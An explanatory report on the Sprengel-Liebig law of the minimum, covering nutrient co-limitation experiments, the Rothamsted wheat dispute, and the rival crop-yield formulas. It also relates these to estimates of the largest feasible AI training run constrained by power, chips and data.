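# Liebig's law of the minimum, nutrient co-limitation, and what they imply for estimates of the largest AI training run

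## Limiting nutrients, and the same question about AI training runs

Liebig's law of the minimum is a rule from agricultural chemistry that a plant's growth depends only on the resource in shortest supply relative to the plant's needs. Adding more of any other resource makes no difference. The rule is named after the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who made it famous in the mid-nineteenth century, although his countryman Carl Sprengel had published the idea by 1828. Ecologists later extended it from single crops to whole grasslands, lakes and oceans, where it is much more doubtful.

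### What plants and plankton need

Plants need light, water and about 20 chemical elements. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, counts an element as essential if a plant cannot complete its life cycle without it, if no other element can perform its function, and if it is directly involved in the plant's nutrition. Liebig's law depends on the second condition, because if another element could do everything potassium does, a shortage of potassium would not have to limit growth.

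Plants use nitrogen to make proteins and DNA, and phosphorus to make DNA, cell membranes and ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Potassium activates at least sixty enzymes, according to *Integrated analysis of multifactorial stress combination impact on citrus plants*. *Mineral nutrients in plants under changing environments* reports that potassium also regulates the cells that open and close leaf pores, and that iron plays a part in photosynthesis. Plants need large amounts of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, but only traces of iron.

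Phytoplankton, the microscopic organisms that photosynthesize in the sunlit top layer of lakes and seas, need much the same things. They never run short of water, but they do run short of light, because it fades quickly with depth. *Processes and patterns of oceanic nutrient limitation* (Moore, Mills, Arrigo et al., 2013) reports that nitrogen makes up more than 7% of a marine microbe's mass and phosphorus around 1%. On average, a microbe contains 16 nitrogen atoms for every phosphorus atom. A cell that is slightly short of metals may hold only two or three iron atoms per million carbon atoms, compared with some 150,000 nitrogen atoms. Iron can still limit growth, because limitation depends on supply relative to need, and seawater often contains almost no iron.

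A limiting nutrient is one whose addition, with nothing else changed, raises growth or yield. Chemical analysis alone cannot show that a nutrient is limiting, because the definition depends on the result of an experiment. Moore and colleagues distinguish limitation from deficiency, which they define as a lack of one element relative to another. Water with fewer than 16 atoms of nitrogen per atom of phosphorus is deficient in nitrogen. But if the water has plenty of both, or the plankton get almost no light, adding nitrogen will not increase growth, so nitrogen is not limiting.

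"Growth" is also ambiguous, because a nutrient can limit either how fast organisms grow or their final amount. Held and Manhart (2024), in *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?*, compare this to a car, whose speed depends on air intake or drag and whose range depends on fuel. Liebig's law in its usual form concerns the final amount.

### The law as arithmetic

Let *N* be the nitrogen available to a crop and *P* the phosphorus, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts of each that one unit of yield requires. Then *N*/*a* is the yield that nitrogen would allow if nothing else were short, and *P*/*b* is the same for phosphorus. The law of the minimum is the statement that the actual yield *Y* is the smaller of the two:

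*Y* = min(*N*/*a*, *P*/*b*)

Potassium, water and so on would each add another term inside the brackets.

In an example with round numbers, a crop needs 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus for every tonne of grain, and the field holds 60 kg of available nitrogen and 20 kg of available phosphorus. There is enough nitrogen for 60/20 = 3 tonnes of grain and enough phosphorus for 20/4 = 5 tonnes. The harvest is therefore 3 tonnes, and nitrogen is the limiting nutrient even though the field holds three times as much nitrogen as phosphorus.

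Suppose the farmer adds 20 kg of phosphorus. There is now enough phosphorus for 10 tonnes, but the harvest stays at 3 because there is only enough nitrogen for 3. If the farmer adds 20 kg of nitrogen instead, the harvest rises to 4 tonnes. Another 20 kg raises it to 5, the most that either nutrient now allows. A further 20 kg provides enough nitrogen for 6 tonnes, but the harvest stays at 5 because phosphorus has become the limiting nutrient. Adding 4 kg of phosphorus then raises the harvest to 6 tonnes.

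On a graph, yield rises in a straight line as nitrogen increases, then goes flat at a sharp corner where *N*/*P* equals *a*/*b*, which is five to one here. Textbooks often illustrate this with a barrel that has staves of unequal length and holds water only up to the top of the shortest one.

The formula treats *a* and *b* as constants, but in real organisms they can vary somewhat. Phytoplankton that run short of phosphorus can replace much of the phosphorus-containing fat in their membranes with other fats, so *b* falls just when phosphorus becomes scarce. Their need for nitrogen is much less flexible. *N* and *P* also have to be the amounts the organism can use. In seawater, organic molecules bind iron, zinc and cobalt so strongly that the usable amount often drops by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, according to *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation* (Saito, Goepfert and Ritt,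 2008).

Saito and colleagues did this calculation for a litre of surface seawater from each of three places: the Sargasso Sea, the Pacific near Hawaii, and a part of the North Pacific that is rich in nitrate but poor in plankton. They divided the concentration of each nutrient in the water by the amount a cell contains per unit of carbon, which gives the quantity of plankton that the nutrient would support by itself. Under Liebig's law, the nutrient with the lowest result is the limiting one. In the Sargasso Sea, nitrogen, phosphorus and iron all had results low enough to be candidates when only their inorganic forms were counted. Saito and colleagues add that an error of a factor of ten in any of these figures would not be surprising, and that the calculation leaves out the recycling of nutrients. The calculation can therefore reduce the number of candidates, but identifying the limiting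 nutrient takes an experiment.

### Four treatments and the patterns they can show

The usual experiment is factorial, meaning it tests every combination of the treatments. With two nutrients there are four: nothing added, nitrogen alone, phosphorus alone, and both. On land, researchers test each combination on plots in a field. At sea, they mostly use bottles of seawater, which they keep for a set time and then compare with untreated bottles.

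*Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities* (Harpole, Ngai and colleagues, 2011) sorts 641 such experiments by outcome and gives definitions that cover the main patterns. The table shows each pattern as harvests in tonnes for the crop above, treated with 60 kg of nitrogen, 20 kg of phosphorus, or both. The top three rows come from the formula. The numbers in the bottom row are only illustrative, because the formula cannot produce them.

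| Pattern | Field at the start | Nothing added | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | 60 kg N, 40 kg P | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Serial limitation | 60 kg N, 20 kg P | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 60 kg N, 12 kg P | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Independent co-limitation | no such field under the law | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In single limitation, growth responds to one nutrient, and adding the other has no effect, even alongside the first. In serial limitation, growth responds to one nutrient alone, and to the other only after the first has been added. This still fits Liebig's law, with the second nutrient only slightly less scarce, relative to need, than the first. In simultaneous co-limitation, growth increases only when both nutrients are added. In *Nutrient co-limitation at the boundary of an oceanic gyre*, Browning, Achterberg and colleagues found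 that in the south-east Atlantic, adding nitrogen or iron alone produced no significant growth in 48 hours, while adding both raised chlorophyll (a stand-in for the amount of phytoplankton) by up to about 40 times. In independent co-limitation, growth responds to either nutrient alone.

The law rules out independent co-limitation because at most one of the two nutrients can increase growth when added alone. If *N*/*a* is smaller than *P*/*b*, extra phosphorus raises the larger ratio and leaves the minimum unchanged. If *P*/*b* is smaller, extra nitrogen has no effect for the same reason, and if the two are equal, neither nutrient helps alone. Simultaneous co-limitation is compatible with the law, but only when the two ratios are equal or very nearly equal. Exact equality looks like a coincidence, unless something in the system keeps pushing the two supplies towards it.

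Super-additive responses are weaker evidence of co-limitation than they look. In the serial row, nitrogen alone adds 2 tonnes, phosphorus alone adds none, and both together add 3, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. Ecologists call this a synergistic response and have often taken it as a sign of co-limitation, but here it results from a strict minimum. *Nitrogen and phosphorus co-limitation in global croplands*, a modelling study, makes the same point about crops. Independent co-limitation can also occur without synergy, as in the bottom row of the table, where the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects.

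The result also depends on the size of the dose. If the serial field gets 20 kg of nitrogen instead of 60, the four harvests become 3, 4, 3 and 4, which indicates single limitation even though the soil is the same. If the simultaneous field starts with 13 kg of phosphorus instead of 12, nitrogen alone adds a quarter of a tonne, so the limitation is now serial. Ordinary variation between plots could easily hide that gain and make the limitation look simultaneous. For such reasons, Held and Manhart consider it necessary to test a whole range of concentrations of each nutrient to reject the law rigorously. That may be too strict, because a clear response to each nutrient alone contradicts the formula at any dose, provided that adding one nutrient does not also free up the other.

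Such a response contradicts the law only for whatever the experimenter measured, which is often a mixture of species. Arrigo (2005), in *Marine microorganisms and global nutrient cycles*, describes waters where extra nitrate feeds most of the phytoplankton, while extra phosphorus feeds a few species that can get their nitrogen from dissolved nitrogen gas. Each species may follow the law exactly while the community still responds to either nutrient.

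### Conflicting uses of "independent"

The word "independent" is confusing in this literature because researchers use it in four ways. For Harpole and colleagues, it means that adding either nutrient alone increases growth. Browning and Moore (2023), in *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, use "independent co-limitation" for nearly the opposite case, where nothing grows until both nutrients are added. (The term for that pattern in Browning's earlier Atlantic paper is "simultaneous co-limitation".) Saito and colleagues call nitrogen and phosphorus independent because they do separate jobs in the cell, unlike zinc and cobalt, which can replace each other in some enzymes. Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke (2011), in *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, mean that an alga's ability to take up one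 nutrient does not depend on the supply of the other.

"Co-limitation" is hardly better. Arrigo had already noted that researchers applied it both where growth needs two nutrients together and where either will do.

From here on, "independent co-limitation" means that growth rises when either nutrient is added alone, and "simultaneous co-limitation" means that growth rises only when both are added. "Co-limitation" on its own covers both patterns but not serial limitation. Where an author uses different terms, this report uses these instead.

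### The same question about training runs

In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting an AI model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips over 72 days, according to the research group Epoch AI. A run needs electricity, chips and data at the same time, much as a crop needs nitrogen and phosphorus. To estimate the largest run that will be feasible by some date, forecasters calculate the largest run each input would allow if nothing else were scarce, then take the lowest of these ceilings. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for the year 2030 and arrived at roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with power as the likely first constraint. This is the formula above with different inputs. Its estimate could be too high if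 several near-shortages add up, or too low if developers can use a plentiful input to save on a scarce one. So it matters whether real systems with several essential inputs follow the law of the minimum, and there is well over a century of experiments on crops, plankton and lakes to consult.

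## The soil analyses and field trials behind the law of the minimum

At the start of the nineteenth century, most agricultural writers thought that plants lived on humus, the dark organic matter that decaying plants and dung leave in the soil. According to this humus theory, roots absorbed a watery extract of humus containing only simple compounds of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. The plant then used an internal "vital force" to make everything else it contained, such as potassium and silicon. Salts and lime were useful only because they helped humus break down and dissolve. The theory's best-known advocate in Germany was Albrecht Thaer, who ran an agricultural school at Celle. Thaer wrote that the soil's fertility depended entirely on humus, in a passage quoted in Georg Schwedt's 2025 edition of Liebig's *Organic Chemistry in its Application to Agriculture and Physiology*.

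The idea of a vital force had some experimental support. In 1800 the Berlin pharmacist Johann Schrader published a prize-winning study in which plants grown in pure water contained more minerals than their seeds, and he concluded that the plants had made the extra minerals. In *Lavoisier und die Anfänge der Agrikulturchemie*, Schwenke (2012) contrasts this with the work of Antoine Lavoisier, who had found that water picks up minerals from glass vessels, and of the Swiss chemist Théodore de Saussure, who argued in 1804 that plants get their minerals from the soil.

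### Sprengel's analyses

Carl Sprengel became a pupil of Thaer's at 15, managed large estates, and enrolled at the University of Göttingen at 34 to study natural science. In 1826 he published analyses of the watery humus extract from several soils, which contained nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates. He had already found salts in plant ash, and de Saussure had shown that roots absorb salts and that leaves take carbon dioxide from the air. Sprengel concluded that the salts in the extract were the real nutrients. Van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham (1999), in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*, consider that he had essentially disproved the humus theory.

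Sprengel had shown that the supposed organic food was full of minerals, but not that plants needed them. Liebig later made this objection. The roots in de Saussure's experiments had absorbed all sorts of dissolved salts, so finding a substance in the ash did not prove that the plant required it. The objection was fair. According to Schwenke, Sprengel's list of essential substances included aluminium, which plants take up but do not generally need. Withholding a substance gives better evidence, and Sprengel did mention trials of this kind. He had once believed that sodium could replace potassium, but experiments convinced him that a plant that needs potassium fails without it.

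Sprengel stated the law of the minimum in 1828, while discussing common salt as a fertilizer. Rain brings some salt to every soil, he wrote, but not always enough for a good crop. Salt had helped some farmers but not others, and he thought that where it failed, the soil may have already had enough salt or lacked another necessary substance. He was already considering supply relative to need, writing that a plant that needs 12 substances will not grow if one is missing, and will always grow poorly if it gets less of one than its nature requires.

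Sprengel based this statement on many analyses of soils and the plants growing on them. Van der Ploeg and colleagues report that he counted 20 elements as nutrients, while Schwenke gives 18 elements and compounds. Much of the original data is lost, possibly in a fire that destroyed Sprengel's academy at Regenwalde in 1859, the year he died, but his 1837 book on soils records the composition of 170 soils and what grew on them. He had already stated the law when he ran his first field trials, after moving to Braunschweig in 1831.

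### Liebig's propositions

Liebig's *Organic Chemistry* of 1840 made the mineral theory famous, although critics complained that it contained no field experiments. Historians disagree about whether it also contains the law of the minimum. Schwedt credits the law to this book, but van der Ploeg and colleagues find no specific discussion of it before 1855 and no clear formulation before the edition of 1862. In 1855 Liebig, in *Principles of Agricultural Chemistry*, set out his views in fifty numbered propositions. Later writers usually quote three of them as the law:

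- If one necessary constituent is absent or deficient, the soil is barren for every crop that needs it, even if all the others are present.
- With equal supplies from the air, crops are in direct proportion to the minerals supplied in the manure.
- In a soil rich in minerals, adding more of the same minerals cannot increase the crop.

The last two describe different parts of one graph. Let *x* be the supply of minerals. While minerals are scarce, yield is *kx*, a straight line through the origin. Once they are plentiful, yield stays at some maximum *M* however much the farmer adds. Joining the two parts gives

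*Y* = min(*kx*, *M*)

This is the same formula as for nitrogen and phosphorus, with *M* as the yield that the other inputs allow. The sharp corner appears only if the proportion holds exactly until the yield reaches *M*. A curve that rises and gradually levels off would fit Liebig's words nearly as well, and he gave no measurements that could decide between the two shapes.

Liebig also wrote that, with soil conditions equal, crops are in proportion to the carbon dioxide and ammonia they receive. He considered ammonia their main source of nitrogen, and counted it as food from the air even when it came in manure. A small table in the same book shows that he meant the crop to be in proportion to minerals or ammonia only when the other is in excess. With ammonia in excess, the crop rises step by step with the minerals. With minerals in excess, it rises with ammonia from "average" to "full" to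 "maximum", and the last entry is "no more". If both proportions held at once, yield would depend on minerals multiplied by ammonia, and adding either one alone would always help, which is the opposite of the law.

Elsewhere he was less strict, writing that a shortage of one constituent "renders the others which are present ineffectual, or diminishes their efficacy". The law of the minimum holds if the others are ineffectual, but if they are only less effective, two nutrients can limit the crop at once. He stated the law most plainly in a footnote about turnips and wheat, where he tied a field's produce to "that mineral ingredient which its soil contains in smallest quantity".

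Liebig stated the law most strictly in his advice on testing soils. He told farmers that if phosphate of lime alone increased the crop, then only phosphate was short, because it would have had no effect if anything else had been short too. This claim rules out independent co-limitation, but Liebig cited no experiment to support his claim.

Liebig had some field experience by then. Mineral manures had made no visible difference in his garden at Giessen, which he put down to its rich soil, so in 1845 he bought about ten acres of nearly barren sand outside the town. He filled flowerpots with the sand, gave each a single mineral manure, and sowed wheat, barley and red clover. No plant got beyond flowering. He then spread a mixture of minerals over most of the land, and by the fourth year the crops were good enough to astonish visitors. These results suggest that the sand was short of several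 nutrients at once and that the mixture supplied them. But he had added the minerals together, and some strips also got dung, sawdust or forest soil, so the trial could not show how the effects of the nutrients combined.

### The dispute over the Rothamsted wheat

The English landowner John Bennet Lawes ran much better trials on his estate at Rothamsted with the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert, a former student of Liebig's. They first sowed their wheat experiment, on a field called Broadbalk, in autumn 1843, and wheat has grown on all or part of the field every year since, according to *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*. They later began the Park Grass experiment on a hay meadow on the estate.

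One plot got nothing, and another got 14 tons of farmyard manure per acre each year. Other plots got artificial fertilizers, including ammonium salts to supply nitrogen and superphosphate, which Lawes and Gilbert at first made from bones and sulphuric acid, according to Rothamsted's 1991 guide to the experiments. Rothamsted's report for 1968 explains that the two men used "mineral manures" to mean salts of phosphorus, potassium, sodium and magnesium, but not nitrogen. The treatments varied somewhat until 1852, when Lawes and Gilbert adopted a scheme that stayed largely the same until 1968, according to Rothamsted's 2018 guide.

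Liebig reprinted many of the early yields to dispute Lawes's interpretation of them. The unmanured plot averaged 1,125 lb of grain per acre a year over seven years, or about 1.3 tonnes per hectare. Most mixtures of minerals gave no perceptible increase. A plot that got ammonium salts every year from 1845 to 1850 produced a total of 10,728 lb per acre, 54% more than the 6,950 lb produced without manure.

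The figures for 1846 cover the four treatments of a factorial experiment, with farmyard manure for comparison. Liebig did not give a year for the gain from minerals alone, but it fits Lawes's comparisons for 1846.

| Treatment, 1846 harvest | Grain, lb per acre | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,207 | 1.35 |
| Liebig's mineral manure | 1,391 | 1.56 |
| Ammonium salts | 1,850 | 2.07 |
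| Mineral manure and ammonium salts | 1,967 | 2.20 |
| Farmyard manure | 1,826 | 2.05 |

Nitrogen was the main shortage. Ammonium salts alone added 643 lb, minerals alone 184 lb, and both together 760 lb. Taken literally, these gains show independent co-limitation, which would contradict the law. But each treatment had only one plot, and the plot with ammonium salts had received phosphate and potash two years earlier. Lawes also suspected that Liebig's manure contained some ammonia, because he could smell it. If he was right, the gain from "minerals" may have come from nitrogen, which would be consistent with the law. A second plot that got nothing in 1846 yielded 1,216 lb, so the 184 lb looks large for a chance difference in soil, though two plots are too few to be sure.

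Lawes concluded that minerals alone could not make land more fertile, and that wheat yields followed the supply of ammonia. He was disputing Liebig's statement from the 1840s that crops rise and fall in exact proportion to the minerals in the manure. Liebig replied that Lawes had quoted him out of context and that the trials proved the mineral theory. He argued that Broadbalk had produced seven crops without manure and without declining, so it must already have contained enough minerals that adding ammonia could help but adding more minerals could not.

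That answer is sound in applying the law of the minimum, with nitrogen as the scarce input, but Liebig's arithmetic fits the law less well. He supposed that the soil held enough minerals for fourteen crops, so adding minerals for one more would raise the yield by at most a fourteenth, or about 80 lb of grain. But if minerals were in excess, the law predicts no gain. His own manure had also raised the yield by 184 lb, more than twice his maximum.

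He also argued that yield was not proportional to ammonia. In 1846, 224 lb of ammonium salts gave 2.8 lb of extra grain per pound of salts, while in 1845, 336 lb had given only 1.8. Falling returns fit a plateau, but they also fit the smoother formulas of the later German agronomists Georg Liebscher and Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich. The Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Some pioneers in plant mineral nutrition* describes both as building on Liebig's work. But the two doses were applied in different seasons, and the unmanured plot's yield varied from 923 to 1,441 lb with the weather. Liebig also calculated that unused ammonium salts had built up in the soil year after year with little effect. This assumed that the salts stayed there, but Rothamsted's 1968 report describes an early finding that a single crop seemed to exhaust their benefit, leaving little or nothing for the next.

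Liebig and Lawes disagreed less about soil exhaustion than they seemed to. Liebig warned that ammonia alone would use up the soil's minerals sooner, and Lawes agreed that they would eventually run short. Lawes had already found that adding minerals to ammonium salts gave more grain, straw or both than ammonium salts alone. This looks like serial limitation, with nitrogen first and some mineral second, which the law allows. Liebig also expected unmanured land to lose fertility every year, which fits the evidence less well. The 1991 guide gives a yield of about 1.2 tonnes per hectare for the plot that had received nothing since 1843, close to its average in the 1840s, although better varieties and cultivation had probably helped.

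Liebig still won the public argument, for a theory that was largely Sprengel's. Van der Ploeg (2002), in *John Lawes' Rothamsted Fertilizer Experiment and Liebig's Polemics*, writes that Liebig "bluffed" that Lawes had done the right experiments but drawn the wrong conclusions, and that Liebig's authority persuaded many scholars.

### Whose law it is

Sprengel complained that Liebig had used his work without proper credit. Liebig once praised him, in the English edition of 1842, for twenty years of effort to show the importance of the soil's inorganic constituents, but British and American readers went on crediting Liebig. Schwenke notes that an 1889 history of chemistry confused Sprengel with a botanist of the same surname. Günter Wendt revived the case in a 1950 biography, and in 1955 the association of German agricultural research stations created a Sprengel-Liebig Medal. Van der Ploeg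 and colleagues proposed in 1999 calling the rule the Sprengel-Liebig law of the minimum. The joint name seems fair, since Sprengel stated the rule 27 years before Liebig's *Principles* and Liebig got people to accept it.

Probably neither of them devised the image of a barrel with unequal staves. It does not appear in Liebig's 1855 book, and its first use is uncertain. Whitson and Walster's American textbook *Soils and Soil Fertility* (1912) credits it to a Dr Dobeneck.

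By then the rule had spread beyond fertilizers. In *Optima and Limiting Factors* (1905), the British plant physiologist F. F. Blackman applied it to photosynthesis. He argued that its rate depends on the slowest of several factors, including light, carbon dioxide and temperature. He imagined a leaf with enough light to use 5 cubic centimetres of carbon dioxide an hour. As the supply of carbon dioxide rises from 1 to 5, photosynthesis rises with it. Beyond 5, photosynthesis increases only if the leaf gets more light. The graph is the same line with a corner, but it shows a rate instead of a final harvest.

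### A missing nutrient and a single limiting nutrient

The early evidence adequately supports the claim that a plant cannot grow without an essential nutrient. It is much weaker for the claim that only one nutrient limits growth at a time, partly because of how Sprengel and Liebig explained failures. When a fertilizer had no effect, they could always reply that the soil already had enough of that nutrient or that something else was missing, so a lack of response could never refute the law of the minimum. Liebig even wrote that a failed experiment can never count against an established natural law.

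Only a crop that responds to each of two nutrients when either is added alone could refute the law. Showing this takes enough repeated plots to tell a real gain from a difference in soil. Sprengel's analyses could not provide that evidence, and Liebig's work in a sand pit did not provide it either. Lawes and Gilbert came closest, but their "minerals" often combined several elements. Their one apparent response to minerals alone came from a manure that smelled of ammonia, so it probably supplied nitrogen too.

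## Fertilizer trials and the formulas fitted to crop yields

A fertilizer trial with one dose can show that a nutrient raises yield. Finding out whether yield rises in a straight line and then levels off abruptly, or bends gradually towards a maximum, takes several doses of each nutrient in many combinations. Agronomists have run such trials since the late nineteenth century, mostly to tell farmers how much fertilizer to buy. They have fitted the results with response functions, formulas that give yield from the amounts of the inputs. These formulas also differ on whether a crop can respond to either of two nutrients, a question the early Rothamsted plots left open.

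### The rival formulas

Let *M* be the highest yield that the climate and the crop variety allow. The law of the minimum then becomes

*Y* = min(*N*/*a*, *P*/*b*, *M*)

where *a* and *b*, as before, are the nitrogen and phosphorus that one tonne of yield requires. Agronomists call this a linear response with a plateau.

Mitscherlich rejected the straight line in 1909. He assumed that each extra kilogram of a nutrient closes the same fraction *c* of the gap between the present yield and the maximum:

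d*Y*/d*N* = *c*(*M* − *Y*)

For a crop that yields nothing without nitrogen, the solution is

*Y* = *M*(1 − e^(−*cN*))

If *c* is 0.005, the first kilogram closes half a percent of the gap. It takes 139 kg to reach half the maximum yield and another 139 kg to reach three quarters. The curve has no corner and never quite reaches *M*.

For several nutrients, agronomists multiply such curves together. The product carries the names of Mitscherlich and the mathematician Bernhard Baule:

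*Y* = *M*(1 − e^(−*cN*))(1 − e^(−*dP*))

In the Mitscherlich–Baule formula, extra nitrogen raises the yield by the same percentage whether phosphorus is scarce or plentiful.

Liebscher had proposed his "law of the optimum" in 1895. It holds that a crop makes better use of a scarce nutrient the closer the other nutrients are to their optimum. Liebscher apparently never wrote it as an equation. Nijland and Schouls (1997), in *The Relation between Crop Yield, Nutrient Uptake, Nutrient Surplus and Nutrient Application*, suggest this one:

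1/*Y* = 1/*M* + *a*/*N* + *b*/*P*

It extends the Michaelis–Menten equation, which biochemists use to calculate the speed of enzyme reactions. The terms on the right are the reciprocals of *M*, *N*/*a* and *P*/*b*, the three yields in the law of the minimum. Only the lowest of these determines the harvest under the law, but all three limit it under the reciprocal formula. If each is 10 tonnes, the harvest is 10 tonnes under the law and 3.3 tonnes under the reciprocal formula.

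Differentiating the reciprocal formula gives d*Y*/d*N* = *aY*²/*N*². At a given supply of nitrogen, the gain from one more kilogram of it is proportional to the square of the yield. More phosphorus raises the yield and therefore also raises this gain, in line with Liebscher's law.

### Where the formulas disagree most

The crop from the earlier examples needs 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus per tonne. If its maximum yield is 10 tonnes, setting *c* to 1/200 and *d* to 1/40 makes the comparison fair. All three formulas then have the same maximum, and the first kilogram of nitrogen has the same effect in each when nothing else is short.

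| Nitrogen, kg | Phosphorus, kg | Plateau, tonnes | Mitscherlich–Baule, tonnes | Reciprocal, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 200 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 40 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 200 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 600 | 120 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The plateau and Mitscherlich–Baule formulas differ by the most tonnes at 200 kg of nitrogen and 40 kg of phosphorus, which are just enough for the maximum yield under the plateau formula. Under Mitscherlich's curve, a crop with just enough of one nutrient and plenty of the other reaches 63% of its maximum. With just enough of both, it reaches 63% of 63%, or 40%. The proportional difference is greatest when both nutrients are very scarce. With 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus, the plateau formula gives about eleven times as much grain as Mitscherlich–Baule. The two formulas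 nearly agree when one nutrient is scarce and the other is abundant.

In practice, researchers fit each formula's coefficients to the harvests separately, so the fitted curves lie much closer together than the columns of the table. A trial can then distinguish the formulas only if it includes plots near the corner or plots with very little of both nutrients. Trials with very low supplies are rare.

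The choice of formula also partly determines, before any data are fitted, whether the result will show co-limitation. Both curved formulas always produce independent co-limitation, because in them adding either nutrient raises the yield at least slightly, while the plateau formula never produces it. A good fit of a curved formula is therefore weak evidence that a crop responded to both nutrients, unless plots given each nutrient alone show the responses directly.

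### Deriving the curves from one model of the soil

The Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit suspected that the rival formulas were variants of a single process, and left an unfinished manuscript on the subject when he died in 1993. Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan (2008) developed the idea in *Integrating the production functions of Liebig, Michaelis–Menten, Mitscherlich and Liebscher into one*.

The model tracks the amount of a dissolved nutrient in the soil. Fertilizer adds to this amount, roots take some up, and a fixed fraction leaks away each day. Growth depends on the amount in the soil through a smooth Michaelis–Menten curve. In equilibrium, supply equals uptake plus leakage, and combining this balance with the growth curve gives the yield as a function of supply.

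Let *y* be the yield as a fraction of the maximum, and let *x* be the supply, scaled so that the straight line of the plateau formula would reach the maximum at *x* = 1. Let *θ* be the share of the nutrient that the crop captures when supply is small, with the rest going to losses. The result of Nijland and colleagues, rewritten with *θ*, is

*θy*² − (1 + *x*)*y* + *x* = 0

If the crop captures all the nutrient, *θ* is 1 and the equation factorizes into (*y* − 1)(*y* − *x*) = 0, whose sensible solution is *y* = min(*x*, 1), Liebig's line with its corner. If nearly all the nutrient leaks away, *θ* is close to 0 and *y* = *x*/(1 + *x*), the smooth Michaelis–Menten curve. At *x* = 1, the crop reaches 50% of its maximum when it captures almost none of the nutrient, 59% when it captures half, 76% when it captures nine tenths, and 91% when it captures 99%. The corner therefore becomes fairly sharp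 only when losses are very small.

The sharp corner in the yield curve comes from the balance between the nutrients entering and leaving the soil, even though the roots respond smoothly. When almost no nutrient is lost from the soil, the roots eventually take up whatever is supplied, so growth must rise with supply until the crop reaches its maximum.

For two nutrients, Nijland and colleagues add a term to the reciprocal formula whose denominator contains the product of nitrogen and phosphorus. Without this term, and with high losses, the model gives the reciprocal curves. When the term dominates, yield at low supplies depends on nitrogen multiplied by phosphorus, roughly as in the Mitscherlich–Baule formula, although Mitscherlich's curve is exponential and the model's is not. With small losses, all these versions approach Liebig's law, and Liebscher's law describes the intermediate cases.

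The derivation is mathematically convincing but has little empirical support. Nijland and colleagues adjusted the model by trial and error until its curves looked right against data on French beans and two kinds of grassland, and they did not claim to have validated it. They also concluded that the data required no product term, but the settings they list for both grassland trials include one.

### Whether high yields use resources more efficiently

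According to *Controversies around resource use efficiency in agriculture* (1996), de Wit concluded from Liebscher's law in 1992 that farms use most resources more efficiently as yields rise, and that intensive farming therefore benefits the environment as well as the farmer. If another kilogram of nitrogen raises yield more when a crop has enough water and phosphorus, a farmer who improves all the growing conditions together should get more from each input. By that reasoning, a region that has to cut its output should stop farming its poorest land and farm its best land intensively, instead of using less fertilizer everywhere.

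The formulas also give different yields when a farmer doubles both nutrients, say from 20 kg of nitrogen and 4 kg of phosphorus to 40 kg and 8 kg. The yield grows by a factor of 2 under the plateau formula, 3.6 under the Mitscherlich–Baule formula and 1.9 under the reciprocal formula. Of the three, only the Mitscherlich–Baule formula gives increasing returns to fertilizer, and only at low supplies, so its graph is S-shaped.

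Nijland and Schouls looked for the S-shape in published trials that raised several nutrients in fixed proportions. One dataset came from maize given nitrogen and phosphorus in three different ratios, and another from natural grassland. In both, yield showed diminishing returns from the start. The later model allows increasing returns on poor, leaky soils with little fertilizer, but hardly any on well-fertilized farmland in western Europe.

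De Wit had also cited American maize yields, which rose almost in a straight line with fertilizer use between 1945 and 1982, without obvious diminishing returns. Nijland and Schouls reply that varieties and farming methods improved over the same years. By their reading of the figures, 40 kg of nitrogen added about 2,000 kg of maize per hectare in both 1945 and 1982. Diminishing returns would have reduced the gain, but better technology made up for it. The total harvest per kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen fell from about 100 kg to 45 kg. In *50 year trends in nitrogen use efficiency of world cropping systems*, Lassaletta, Billen and Grizzetti plotted yield against total nitrogen input for countries from 1961 to 2009 and found mostly curves rather than straight lines.

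These objections refute the idea that fertilizer alone brings rising returns, but they are consistent with a weaker version of de Wit's argument. A better crop variety or better pest control can raise *M*, and then the same amount of nitrogen produces more grain under either curved formula. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which inputs to hold constant.

### Statistical tests of the law

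Agricultural economists took up the law in the 1980s because they distrusted the usual polynomial formulas for fertilizer advice, such as a quadratic with terms in *N*, *P*, *N*², *P*² and *NP*. A polynomial allows one nutrient to make up for another and has no plateau. Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology*, explain that fertilizer recommendations based on polynomials therefore tend to be higher than those based on Liebig's formula.

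Neither formula is a special case of the other, so comparing them requires a "non-nested" test. This test treats each formula in turn as true and checks whether the other can explain what the first leaves unexplained. It can reject one formula, both, or neither.

*Testing a von Liebig Crop Response Function against Polynomial Specifications* (Ackello-Ogutu, Paris and Williams, 1985) compared Liebig's linear plateau formula with a quadratic and a square-root polynomial, using data on maize fertilized with phosphorus and potassium. The tests tended to reject the polynomials but not Liebig's formula.

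In *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, Grimm, Paris and Williams (1987) tested the plateau formula against the polynomial that Hexem and Heady had preferred. They used five experiments from Hexem and Heady's 1978 collection, with trials in the western United States on maize for grain, maize for silage, wheat, cotton and sugar beet. They rejected the polynomial for grain maize, wheat and cotton, but not for silage maize or sugar beet. They did not reject the plateau formula for any crop.

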